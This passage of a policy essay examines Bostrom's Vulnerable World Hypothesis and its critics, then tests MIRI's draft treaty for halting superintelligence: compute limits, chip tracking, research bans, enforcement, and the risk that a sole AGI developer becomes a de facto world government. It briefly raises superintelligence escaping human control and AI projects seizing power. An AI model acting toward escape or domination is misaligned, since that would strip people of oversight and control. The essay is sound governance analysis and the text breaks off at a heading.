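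In "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and the world faces warming of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of the 3 to 4.5 in Bostrom's real-world forecasts. Each driver or factory has a negligible effect, but together they ruin civilisation, which makes this a Type-2b vulnerability. The scenario again calls mainly for global governance, to stop countries from leaving the sacrifices to others. Ordinary regulation would be enough within each country, because emissions take years to build up and officials can punish polluters afterwards.

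Finally, in the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the whole planet into "strange matter", a hypothetical substance. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain a hidden mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The strangelet scenario illustrates a Type-0 vulnerability, in which even perfectly coordinated actors would go ahead because they sincerely believe that the benefits outweigh the risks.

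Neither policing nor global governance directly corrects a mistake that everyone makes, because a world authority would have approved the experiment too. It could help only if somebody noticed the danger in time, and it could then stop less cautious laboratories from continuing.

### Four ways to stabilise the world

Bostrom considers four ways to keep such a vulnerability from leading to catastrophe. The most obvious is to restrict technological development. Stopping it completely would mean ending nearly all inventive activity, which he thinks would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate for ever. He thinks it more sensible to avoid particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bombs easier to build in exchange for slightly cheaper nuclear power. He also supports differential technological development, or slowing dangerous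 technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Another way to reduce the danger is to change people's motives. This could help a great deal when only a few governments matter, since nobody would worry about a safe first strike if the rivals got along as Finland and Sweden do. It would help much less against easy nukes. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the danger from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent.

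Halving the residual is unlikely to prevent disaster, because nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to cause one. Suppose the residual contains 1,000 people, and the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Cutting the residual to 500 prevents disaster only if the number needed is between 501 and 1,000, which has a probability of log(2)/log(1,000), or about 10 per cent. If the uncertainty covers six tenfold ranges instead of three, the probability is about 5 per cent.

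That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance, which Bostrom thinks could together stabilise most vulnerabilities. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", an Orwellian name he says he chose deliberately. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the video and may question the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other people monitor the officers.

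He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that is about $1.1 trillion, slightly over 1 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates and under 1 per cent after adjusting for price differences between countries. He does not claim that anyone could run it so cheaply yet. He thinks it might even save money by reducing crime and the number of prisons.

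Bostrom concedes that these remedies could do great harm. Surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. People might become bland and cautious if they thought everything they said was being recorded. Global governance could reduce useful competition between countries, become sluggish, and drift from what the public wants. If a special interest or a pernicious ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that something better was possible.

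### What he claims and what he only supposes

Critics often read Bostrom's paper as a plea to put the whole world under surveillance, and he partly invited this reading. His summary for policymakers says that a general capacity to deal with inventions like easy nukes "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before anyone makes the invention.

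But this describes what it would take to be safe from every such invention, and he does not claim that any exist. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks this possibility gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, roughly in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Someone who put that probability at 20 per cent would have about a fifth as strong a reason as someone who was certain. The reason is also *pro tanto*, meaning that other reasons can outweigh it, and he does not judge whether they do.

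Bostrom more firmly doubts that the surveillance or the world authority could be built in time if work began only once a black ball came into sight. He points out that the danger of nuclear war was plain to everyone for decades, yet governments achieved only limited disarmament. Negotiations take years, while a blogger might need only days after a laboratory result is published to explain how to turn it into a weapon. He discusses building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since somebody could later switch it fully on. Requiring several independent parties to approve each use might reduce that risk.

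### Whether this would be a world government

Bostrom usually writes of "global governance", but he means much more by it than diplomats do. He means a capacity to secure cooperation reliably when countries have very strong incentives to cheat or stay out of an agreement. He also describes it as an institution "capable of imposing its will on any nation".

It would need this capacity only for the gravest problems, and could leave many others to individual countries. But the list of grave problems is long, and includes preventing wars between great powers, suppressing arms races in weapons of mass destruction, and regulating races to develop technologies that might be black balls. By Wendt's standard, power over organised violence matters most, so leaving schools and taxes to individual countries would not stop such a body from being a world state.

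The six tests give a similar result. The body would have to bind every state, and none could safely withdraw. It would have to decide for itself which new inventions were dangerous, because it would exist to handle inventions its founders could not foresee. Bostrom suggests it might keep its own nuclear weapons in case a country tried to break out. It could enforce its rules on individuals through national police forces, as long as it could compel every government to use them.

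He does not require that people accept its authority as rightful. He writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would theoretically be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He calls this a form of de facto global governance. In the terms used here, a power that could impose solutions on everyone else whenever it chose would be a de facto world government.

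So the general capacity that Bostrom describes would amount to a world government in practice, even if it rarely acted and left most subjects alone. Protecting against one known danger would not necessarily require a world government. He notes that the Montreal Protocol successfully dealt with damage to the ozone layer, and he suggests that efforts to make the world safer might start with partial measures such as tighter checks on biology laboratories. An AI agency would also be a partial measure, but it would have to restrain the strongest states, which checks on laboratory staff do not require.

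### Where dangerous AI belongs

Bostrom lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that might create a situation like the safe first strike. One of his concerns is a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

Bostrom illustrates this kind of race with the Manhattan Project. In 1942 its scientists wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations showed that it would not. He asks what they would have done if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and settling the question would have taken ten more years. They would have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Neither side in this example wants a catastrophe, but each accepts a risk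 to the whole world because it fears what its rival will do.

As long as only a few companies and governments can build dangerous AI, this is the best description of the problem. The remedy is global governance, which needs hardly any surveillance of ordinary people. Unfortunately, the companies and governments that need restraining are also the best able to resist it.

If many people could build dangerous AI, it would be closer to easy nukes. But while destroying a city with a bomb takes someone who wants to destroy it, a person could cause an AI catastrophe while trying to get rich or cure a disease. There would be as many potential culprits as in a Type-1 vulnerability, but with the ordinary motives of a Type-2 one, so even eliminating the apocalyptic residual would not make the world safe.

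Bostrom and two colleagues call a similar problem the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning people can each act alone and they disagree about whether acting is wise, the most optimistic of them is likely to act. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *q* of launching a dangerous system in a given period, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent for five developers, 63 per cent for a hundred and over 99 per cent for five hundred. Real developers are not independent, because they copy and watch each other, but the chance would still tend to rise as cheaper training brought in more of them.

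At that stage the world would need both remedies. Governments would have to find small projects inside their borders, and something would have to ensure that every government did so. An AI body would need the most power over major states early on, and would have to reach further into private life later.

AI could also resemble the strangelets case if all the leading experts agreed that a system was safe and were wrong. Ending the race would not prevent this mistake, though it would leave more time to find it. A sole-developer body could make the same mistake as a company, with no rival laboratory to point it out. This is a reason to prefer a halting body, at least until people understand such systems much better.

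### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson answered an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had heard many people in technology claim that small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage with germs, computers and other tools, but he had never seen a data series that showed this. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who thought that a person working alone could kill no more people in 2012 than 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had looked at an index of weapons' lethality and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large teams.

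This is good evidence that the world is not steadily sliding towards easy nukes, but weaker evidence about a sudden discovery. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. A chart of explosives up to 1944 would have supported him. Lethality per dollar can also mislead, because a thief does not pay for a weapon's development. One of Hanson's readers made this point about nuclear weapons, and it applies at least as well to stolen AI models.

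Hanson's evidence concerns small groups, but the same index shows that states' ability to harm each other grew enormously. As long as only a few developers can build frontier AI, states and large companies are the main worry.

Hanson's other objection is about method. Lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law", because rules written for extreme cases tend to work badly in ordinary ones, and Hanson fears the same will be true of policy built around very unlikely disasters. It may also be impossible to weigh extreme scenarios that call for more governance against equally extreme ones that call for less. Hanson thinks someone should look for overlooked drawbacks of governance as hard as Bostrom looks for overlooked benefits. He adds that existing institutions seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing their response to predictions about nanotechnology.

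Bostrom's paper can't settle whether to create a world authority, because it gives reasons on only one side, though he never claimed to have weighed everything. Hanson wants people to improve the quality of government before expanding it, so that they can gain the benefits of more governance with fewer of the drawbacks. They mainly disagree about whether there is time to do that.

### A world that breaks without a black ball

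David Manheim thinks Bostrom's list of vulnerabilities is incomplete. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, he argues that civilisation could collapse even if every ball in the urn were white or grey. Each new technology relies on others, and companies cut spare capacity to become more efficient, so the whole system becomes easier to break over time.

In his simplest model, a system fails if any one of its parts does. If part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, independently of the rest, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ), which is one minus the product of the parts' chances of surviving. A system of fifty parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, has about a 39 per cent chance of failing. Real systems have backups, but the backups may depend on the same supplier. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to protect themselves against shortages found out that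 all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory.

Manheim expects companies to spend too little on preventing this. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it ignores any further harm its failure would do to others. Moderate precautions may even make things worse, because rarer failures give people more time to build complicated systems on top of weak ones.

His conclusion that collapse becomes nearly certain depends on several assumptions, and he says the hypothesis fails if some of them are false. Future technologies might favour robustness, or people might become rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity. Engineers have already designed computer networks to be resilient.

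Manheim agrees with Bostrom that restricting technology and effective global governance would help. But he sees no use in preventive policing or in changing people's motives, because a fragile world can collapse without anyone committing a crime. Such a world needs investment in resilience, and an authority with the power to require it would look more like a building inspectorate than a police force.

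His argument also counts against some designs for controlling AI. A remote off-switch in every advanced chip, or a few facilities holding most of the world's frontier compute, would be the kind of shared component whose failure could affect everyone at once. If economies came to rely on AI, a mistake at the controlling body could shut down hospitals and power grids on several continents.

### Safety by other means

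Some critics doubt that the world would need such drastic remedies. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technology will keep developing. But the small number of would-be destroyers is reassuring only if it takes many of them to cause a disaster, and a race between governments could end in catastrophe even though all of them want to survive. Bostrom's hypothesis is also explicitly conditional on continued technological development, so the possibility of stopping dangerous research doesn't refute it, and stopping such research is one of the remedies he proposes.

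In *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect* (2025), the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as random draws from an urn when people could study what the urn contains. A good mechanic does not know every part of a car but has a mental map of what the main parts do and which tend to fail. Researchers could draw a similar map of technologies, including ones that nobody has built yet, and mark the dangerous areas in advance.

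Such a map would help governments act before a crisis, and would weaken Bostrom's case for a general capacity to deal with surprises. But somebody would still have to keep people away from the dangerous branches, and if every country had to stay away, the problem of global governance would return. The map might also guide people who want to do harm. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous knowledge.

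Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by resisting totalitarianism. He argues that oppression can make people want to destroy civilisation, and names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional character is not evidence about real terrorists, and by Bostrom's reckoning even halving the residual would achieve little. The argument is more useful as a warning that, if oppression does have this effect, a surveillance state built to stop such people might also produce more of them.

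Nielsen would rather make the world safer without giving up liberal institutions. He contrasts the vulnerable world with a "Friendly World", in which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under present conditions. He says that for most of his life he implicitly believed we live in a Friendly World, but he now doubts that open, aggressive research can continue for ever. He wants to align markets with differential technological development, so that companies profit from protecting people. Companies currently supply too little protection because most of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. A tax on the harm that AI does might help, but it is hard to tax a company for a disaster before it happens, and nobody would be left to collect the tax afterwards.

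### The defence of liberal institutions

A bolder reply is that we should draw from the urn faster even if it contains black balls. Most dangerous technologies have some antidote. For example, cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could protect people from engineered viruses. If many people invent at once, the antidote is more likely to arrive before the danger or along with it, and faster invention shortens the wait if the antidote is late. On this view, free research and open markets protect people better than any central authority could, because officials who ban a dangerous technology will often delay its antidote by mistake. Bans also restrain peaceful companies more than governments like North Korea's, which ignore them.

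The weakness in this argument is that an antidote must be delivered as well as discovered. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, whereas someone may need to release a virus only once. Faster invention also brings the next danger sooner, so dangerous periods become shorter but more frequent. Bostrom also assumes, in defining a Type-1 vulnerability, that ordinary defences are not enough. With superintelligence, the antidote might have to be ready beforehand, because there might not be time to invent one after a system escaped control.

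Defenders of liberal institutions have a stronger argument when they ask why a world authority would use its power well. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to a safe first strike "becomes trivial", because the authority would forbid it. But an authority with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Governments have full power over domestic farm policy, yet many pay for subsidies that waste money and damage the environment, because farmers lobby hard and taxpayers barely notice. A world authority would have its own lobbies, and its voters would have even less influence over it.

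A world government might also create the dangers it was meant to prevent. Its leaders would have reason to develop advanced weapons and AI themselves to stay stronger than any rebel, and they might suppress harmless inventions that threatened their position. Governments committed some of the worst mass killings in history against their own people, and abolishing rival states would not have stopped them. In a note, Bostrom considers a version of this worry in which rulers no longer need their subjects because machines do the work and the policing. He suspects that such rulers would often have less reason to kill, since they would be rich and secure without it, but he doesn't claim to know.

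These objections are strongest against an authority with a general mandate over technology and the surveillance to enforce it. They have less force against a body that only stops very large AI training runs, because it would have little use for cameras in people's homes and no need for an arsenal of its own inventions. Many people who reject a world government accept international agreements and monitoring for nuclear weapons, and Bostrom himself recommends beginning with particular technologies. He favours a general capacity because the next black ball might be something nobody has thought of. Governments have already thought of dangerous AI, so advocates of controlling it need to ask only for the powers that AI requires.

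## A body that halts AI, tested on a published draft treaty

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that sets out the powers they think a worldwide halt would need. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with comments on each, and MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) condenses them. The researchers call many of their numbers guesses and accept that no government is ready to sign. They cite many older treaties as evidence that governments can agree to such measures, but don't claim that those treaties show the measures would work for AI.

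A related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two texts share most of their wording but give the decisions to different people, which changes the results of some of the six tests.

### The ban and how it would work

Every member would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory build it. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell beforehand which system will cross that line, so the draft treaty limits training compute, chips and research instead. It would treat anyone who trained a model beyond the limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their intent.

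The agreement's main limit is 10^24 FLOP for training a new model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much to train V3, so developers could no longer train models that large. They could keep offering existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed the limit by mid-2025, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The agreement also allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

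Inspectors can enforce limits on training only if they know where the chips are. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to place it in a declared facility within 120 days. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If inspectors could not establish what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

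### Who would decide

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections and adjust the limits, and either government could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the Body's head could immediately change the compute limits, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

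The other members could make recommendations, attend a review conference every three years and send a representative to the division that classifies research. They would have no vote on amendments, which would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed on them.

In the book's draft, the council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten countries elected for two-year terms. It decides almost everything by majority, and no member has a veto. Eight countries could therefore order a surprise inspection in the United States against its wishes. An amendment to the treaty would fail if a single member objected, so the council could not easily enlarge its own mandate. The two-member council, by contrast, could rewrite its mandate but could never overrule either of its members.

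### Results of the six tests

| Test | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | One subject, with wide edges | The same, with a broader ban on research |
| 2. Control over its own powers | Yes, if the United States and China agree | Partial: adjusts limits by majority, but amendments need every member |
| 3. Force | Borrows it; states can refuse | Borrows it; states can refuse |
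| 4. Reach to individuals | Mostly through national laws | Mostly through national laws |
| 5. Universality | Nearly complete in practice | Nearly complete in practice |
| 6. Freedom to withdraw | Mainly on paper | Mainly on paper |

An authority that deals only with AI and can't levy taxes or run schools falls well short of world government as Rawls understood it, though its remit would still be wide. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers. Members would also need permission to sell non-members any chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including many of those in phones and cars.

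The two-member council has more control over its own powers than the Security Council has over its own, at least in relation to other countries. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could temporarily change technical limits, but any member could decide for itself that a project was an imminent danger and attack it. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. In Schmitt's sense, then, sovereignty would stay with the states.

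The coalition would have inspectors but no troops. Members could use force against a dangerous project, but none would have to. The Council would review each attack afterwards. It acts by consensus, so the United States could apparently block a finding against an American attack. Either of the two strongest states could also block a surprise inspection of its own territory. Each would therefore depend on its own spies to watch the other, and the agreement requires both to run independent verification programmes. The coalition could not overrule the strongest state. It would rely on the two strongest wanting a halt, or fearing each other enough to keep to one, so it would be closer to the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed than to a government.

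Each member would have to set up an agency and pass laws to punish forbidden research, so most people would deal only with their own authorities. But American and Chinese officials could directly interview researchers in other countries, work as auditors inside selected organisations there, and refuse permission for a training run in Lyon or Seoul. Employees could also report violations straight to the Technical Body, and confidentiality clauses in their contracts could not prevent this. These powers reach further than those of the OPCW, which does not track where chemists work.

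The agreement comes closest to world government in applying its ban to countries that have not joined. It covers them because a halt that only the United States and China observed would last only until the next developer caught up, which Scher and colleagues thought would take a couple of years. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members could attack their AI projects.

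Treaties normally bind only the states that accept them. The drafters appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would probably deny that training an AI model is one. A Security Council resolution would be a firmer basis, if no permanent member vetoed it.

A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. Other members could still attack it after it left if it seemed to be building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They also mention harsher options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. A small country would gain almost no freedom by leaving, though a great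 power willing to risk war might gain some. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case in which sanctions were not enough.

This is not a world state by Weber's or Wendt's standard, because nobody would have a monopoly on legitimate force and the two strongest states would have no authority above them. Most other countries would still live under rules they could not vote on and could hardly escape. The arrangement amounts to a joint hegemony of two powers over one technology, and the governments of countries such as Brazil or Indonesia might take little comfort in the fact that it is not a world state. The book's draft treats those governments more fairly, because it gives each of them a vote in a conference of all members. It is also more like a world government, since a majority could bind the United States and China as well.

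MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then exchange information about their systems, and only later negotiate limits. This plan would deliberately move from dialogue to global governance, as Kratsios warned against. But both governments would have to consent to each new stage, so either could stop the process.

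### What researchers may do

The restrictions on research are among the most state-like powers in the agreement, because they limit what individuals may study. They cover research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. A division of the Technical Body would classify such work as either "controlled", which officials would monitor, or "banned", which nobody could fund, teach or publish. People could still do research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it did not advance general abilities.

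That line would be hard to draw. A student who finds a way to train a medical model with half the data may have found a way to do the same for any model. Officials could also move the line as the field changed, subject to the Council's veto, so researchers could not be sure that a legal project would still be legal next year.

Enforcement would be more intrusive the more people it covered. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier AI. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge. A modest agency could interview 5,000 people and keep track of their jobs. Doing the same for 70,000 would be very unusual for a democracy in peacetime, and doing it for millions would take something like a police state.

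The drafters target the smaller groups. They suggest offering incentives as well as penalties, much as Western governments paid Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s to do peaceful work. In a footnote, however, they suggest governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The book's draft is stricter, since it would also restrict research into kinds of AI other than machine learning and let the agency monitor researchers' whereabouts.

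American law provides the closest precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy was constitutional. The United States has had this law for eighty years without becoming a tyranny. But hardly anyone outside government and its contractors needed to know how to design a bomb, whereas machine learning is an ordinary university subject and the basis of a large industry.

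It is also doubtful that inspectors could verify the ban. Aaron Scher, one of the drafters, said in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that verification looked pretty hard and was one of the plan's weak points. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but they might miss a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers. Governments would then have to accept that risk or watch many more people.

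### Force against those who refuse

Members that suspected someone of building superintelligence could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in an emergency, they would have to try measures such as sanctions first. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and stop once the danger had passed. They could not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

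This is almost the opposite of Weber's monopoly, because every member could use force on evidence it had judged for itself. That makes the coalition less like a world state. It does not necessarily make it safer, because a government could attack by mistake or use the danger of AI as an excuse.

As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it failed to comply with weapons inspections. States already use force against suspected weapons programmes without a world government. But Iraq also shows that they can act on faulty evidence. The United States invaded it in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist, and a secret AI project might be harder to identify than a weapons factory.

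The agreement allows attacks on members too, and it gathers chips into declared facilities partly so that other states could disable them more easily. This threat would be much less effective against a country with nuclear weapons. The countries most able to build superintelligence would therefore be the hardest to coerce, and weak non-members the easiest.

### How the drafters answer the charge of tyranny

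Belrose raised the fear of global tyranny in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Scher and colleagues discuss it as authoritarianism, and concede that governments could abuse a system that centralises AI chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. Their main reply is that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, perhaps with government help. If its makers can control it, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. A halt would give the world time to set up institutions that could prevent this.

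This comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't fit easily with the rest of their argument. They think developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence, and that building it soon would therefore probably cause human extinction, leaving nobody to rule. A tyranny of one to ten people is a concern mainly for readers who are more optimistic about controlling AI. Some of those readers may also expect several companies to reach superintelligence at about the same time, which would leave no single group in charge.

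They also point out that governments already control exports, inspect nuclear plants, restrict the publication of nuclear research and watch their own citizens. They propose safeguards such as narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. But Belrose worried about a global and permanent tyranny, and national surveillance is a poor guide to that risk because people can flee a country that abuses it. The two vetoes would help the United States and China protect themselves from each other, but wouldn't protect anyone from a policy that suited both.

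### What happens as training gets cheaper

The agreement starts with a small number of large data centres. An H100 AI chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city, and its power lines are visible in satellite images. But Scher and colleagues assume the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. They warn that if this continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

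To estimate how quickly this could happen, suppose training a certain system takes 10^24 FLOP today, and one chip can sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will be 10^24 / *g*^5 FLOP after five years. Dividing that by the chip's speed gives the training time in seconds.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | FLOP needed after five years | Time on one chip | Time on 16 chips |
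|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 79 years | 5 years |
| 1.8 times | 5 × 10^22 | 4 years | 3 months |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^21 | 4 months | 1 week |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^20 | 4 days | 6 hours |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that chips stay the same and that the work divides perfectly among them, and it ignores memory limits, which might prevent a single chip from training such a model. Scher and colleagues make more optimistic assumptions about speed and find that 16 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in two years even without better methods. They chose 16 as the limit for unmonitored clusters partly because two years seemed impractically long. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after five years an unmonitored cluster of that size could do the same job within about a week.

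The chosen starting point matters less than one might expect. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and the drafters believe that models trained with 10^24 FLOP by the methods of 2025 are safe. If the dangerous level were a thousand times higher, the times in the table would apply only after a further delay of just over six years at a threefold annual rate, or less than four years at a sixfold rate.

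The rate is quite uncertain. The figure of three comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly improvement of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about four. Six times a year is slightly above the interval but could happen if AI systems took over more of the research.

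Gundlach and colleagues (2025), however, found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured improvement came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. If this is right, people with a few chips would benefit more slowly than the table implies. All these estimates predate the models of 2026, and averages can hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone (the design behind today's language models) saved about as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

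### From data centres to ordinary computers

As the necessary compute falls, enforcers have to look for smaller clusters and change their methods. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to become quite difficult below 100. Their timetable therefore puts the largest clusters under monitoring on the first day and allows up to two years for the smallest. Satellites help to find the big sites. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, the drafters rely more on compensation for owners, sting operations and monitoring of the black market, through which smugglers have probably already brought at least 100,000 H100s into China. They list no method of finding single chips, and their timetable gives "never" as the date for registering them.

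That would be acceptable only as long as nobody could do anything dangerous with a single chip. If somebody could, anyone with a powerful computer would be a suspect, instead of just a few hundred companies. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers, according to MIRI, so a job that takes it four days would take a home computer with enough memory between 11 days and 5 weeks.

To stop this, governments might have to register graphics cards, require software that reports what they are doing, and search people's homes. They would have to watch nearly everyone, because training a forbidden model would look the same from outside as playing a demanding game. This would be a step towards the universal surveillance that Bostrom imagined for a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is feasible and say it is certainly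 not morally desirable.

The body would also need more powers if existing models became dangerous to run. The agreement mostly restricts training, because its drafters judged in August 2025 that the models of the time could do little to advance research towards superintelligence. Developers have since replaced those models with more capable ones. If people could use a finished model to design its successors, inspectors would have to monitor what people asked AI systems to do, as well as how developers trained them. AI companies already monitor some requests, for example to detect attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know whether that monitoring is comprehensive. They want governments to act early partly for this reason.

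### Whether limits on research would keep enforcement narrow

The drafters would respond to falling thresholds by slowing the improvement that causes them. The past rate of improvement came from thousands of researchers who could publish freely and test ideas on many chips. A halt would take away most of those chips, end open publication and move many of the researchers to other work. If that reduced the yearly improvement to 1.3 times, a figure chosen only for illustration, the system in the example would still need 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP after five years. Training it would take 21 years on one chip or 16 months on sixteen. The Technical Body could also lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, and the drafters mention eight H100s as a possibility.

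Nobody has tried such a ban, so the size of its effect is a guess. Researchers have already published the methods that work today, and governments can't recall them. A limit on compute would also give anyone trying to evade it a strong reason to look for more efficient methods. Permitted work on narrow applications might also bring some gains. The drafters expect some progress to continue despite the ban, so they want inspectors to test the models that members train legally.

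Even if the limits worked and spared governments from policing home computers, forbidding people to publish a mathematical method would interfere with their speech and thought. But the limits would fall on thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, while policing home computers would affect hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with AI research. If a halt is necessary at all, the limits seem much the lighter burden. They would still be a heavy burden for the specialists, and officials would be tempted to extend them to neighbouring fields whenever someone made an unexpected discovery.

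Whether this could last depends on the length of the halt. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to go on for decades, until researchers have learned to build superintelligence safely. If training efficiency improved threefold every year for twenty years, a training run that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take so few that one chip could finish it in less than a second. That is absurd, so the trend must stop at some point, but nobody knows when. The drafters suspect that there is still plenty of room for improvement, because people learn from far less data than AI models do. For the first few years, a halting body could probably confine its work to data centres, chip factories and a limited number of laboratories. After that, it could stay narrow only if the limits on research held.

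## A body that builds advanced AI as the sole developer

The halting body in MIRI's draft treaty would depend on inspectors and on governments willing to act on their findings. A sole-developer body would also own the most capable AI in the world. Even if its charter were as narrow as the Universal Postal Union's, its staff would have a superintelligence to work with. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that whoever builds AGI first might become a de facto world government, even if nobody planned it.

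Forethought describes the note as work in progress, from research it doesn't currently plan to continue, and says the recommendations are weakly held. It gives no probability that the first project would end up ruling the world, but it considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, "fairly likely" and thinks the possibility of a world government emerging from one is worth taking seriously.

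### How the first project could come to rule

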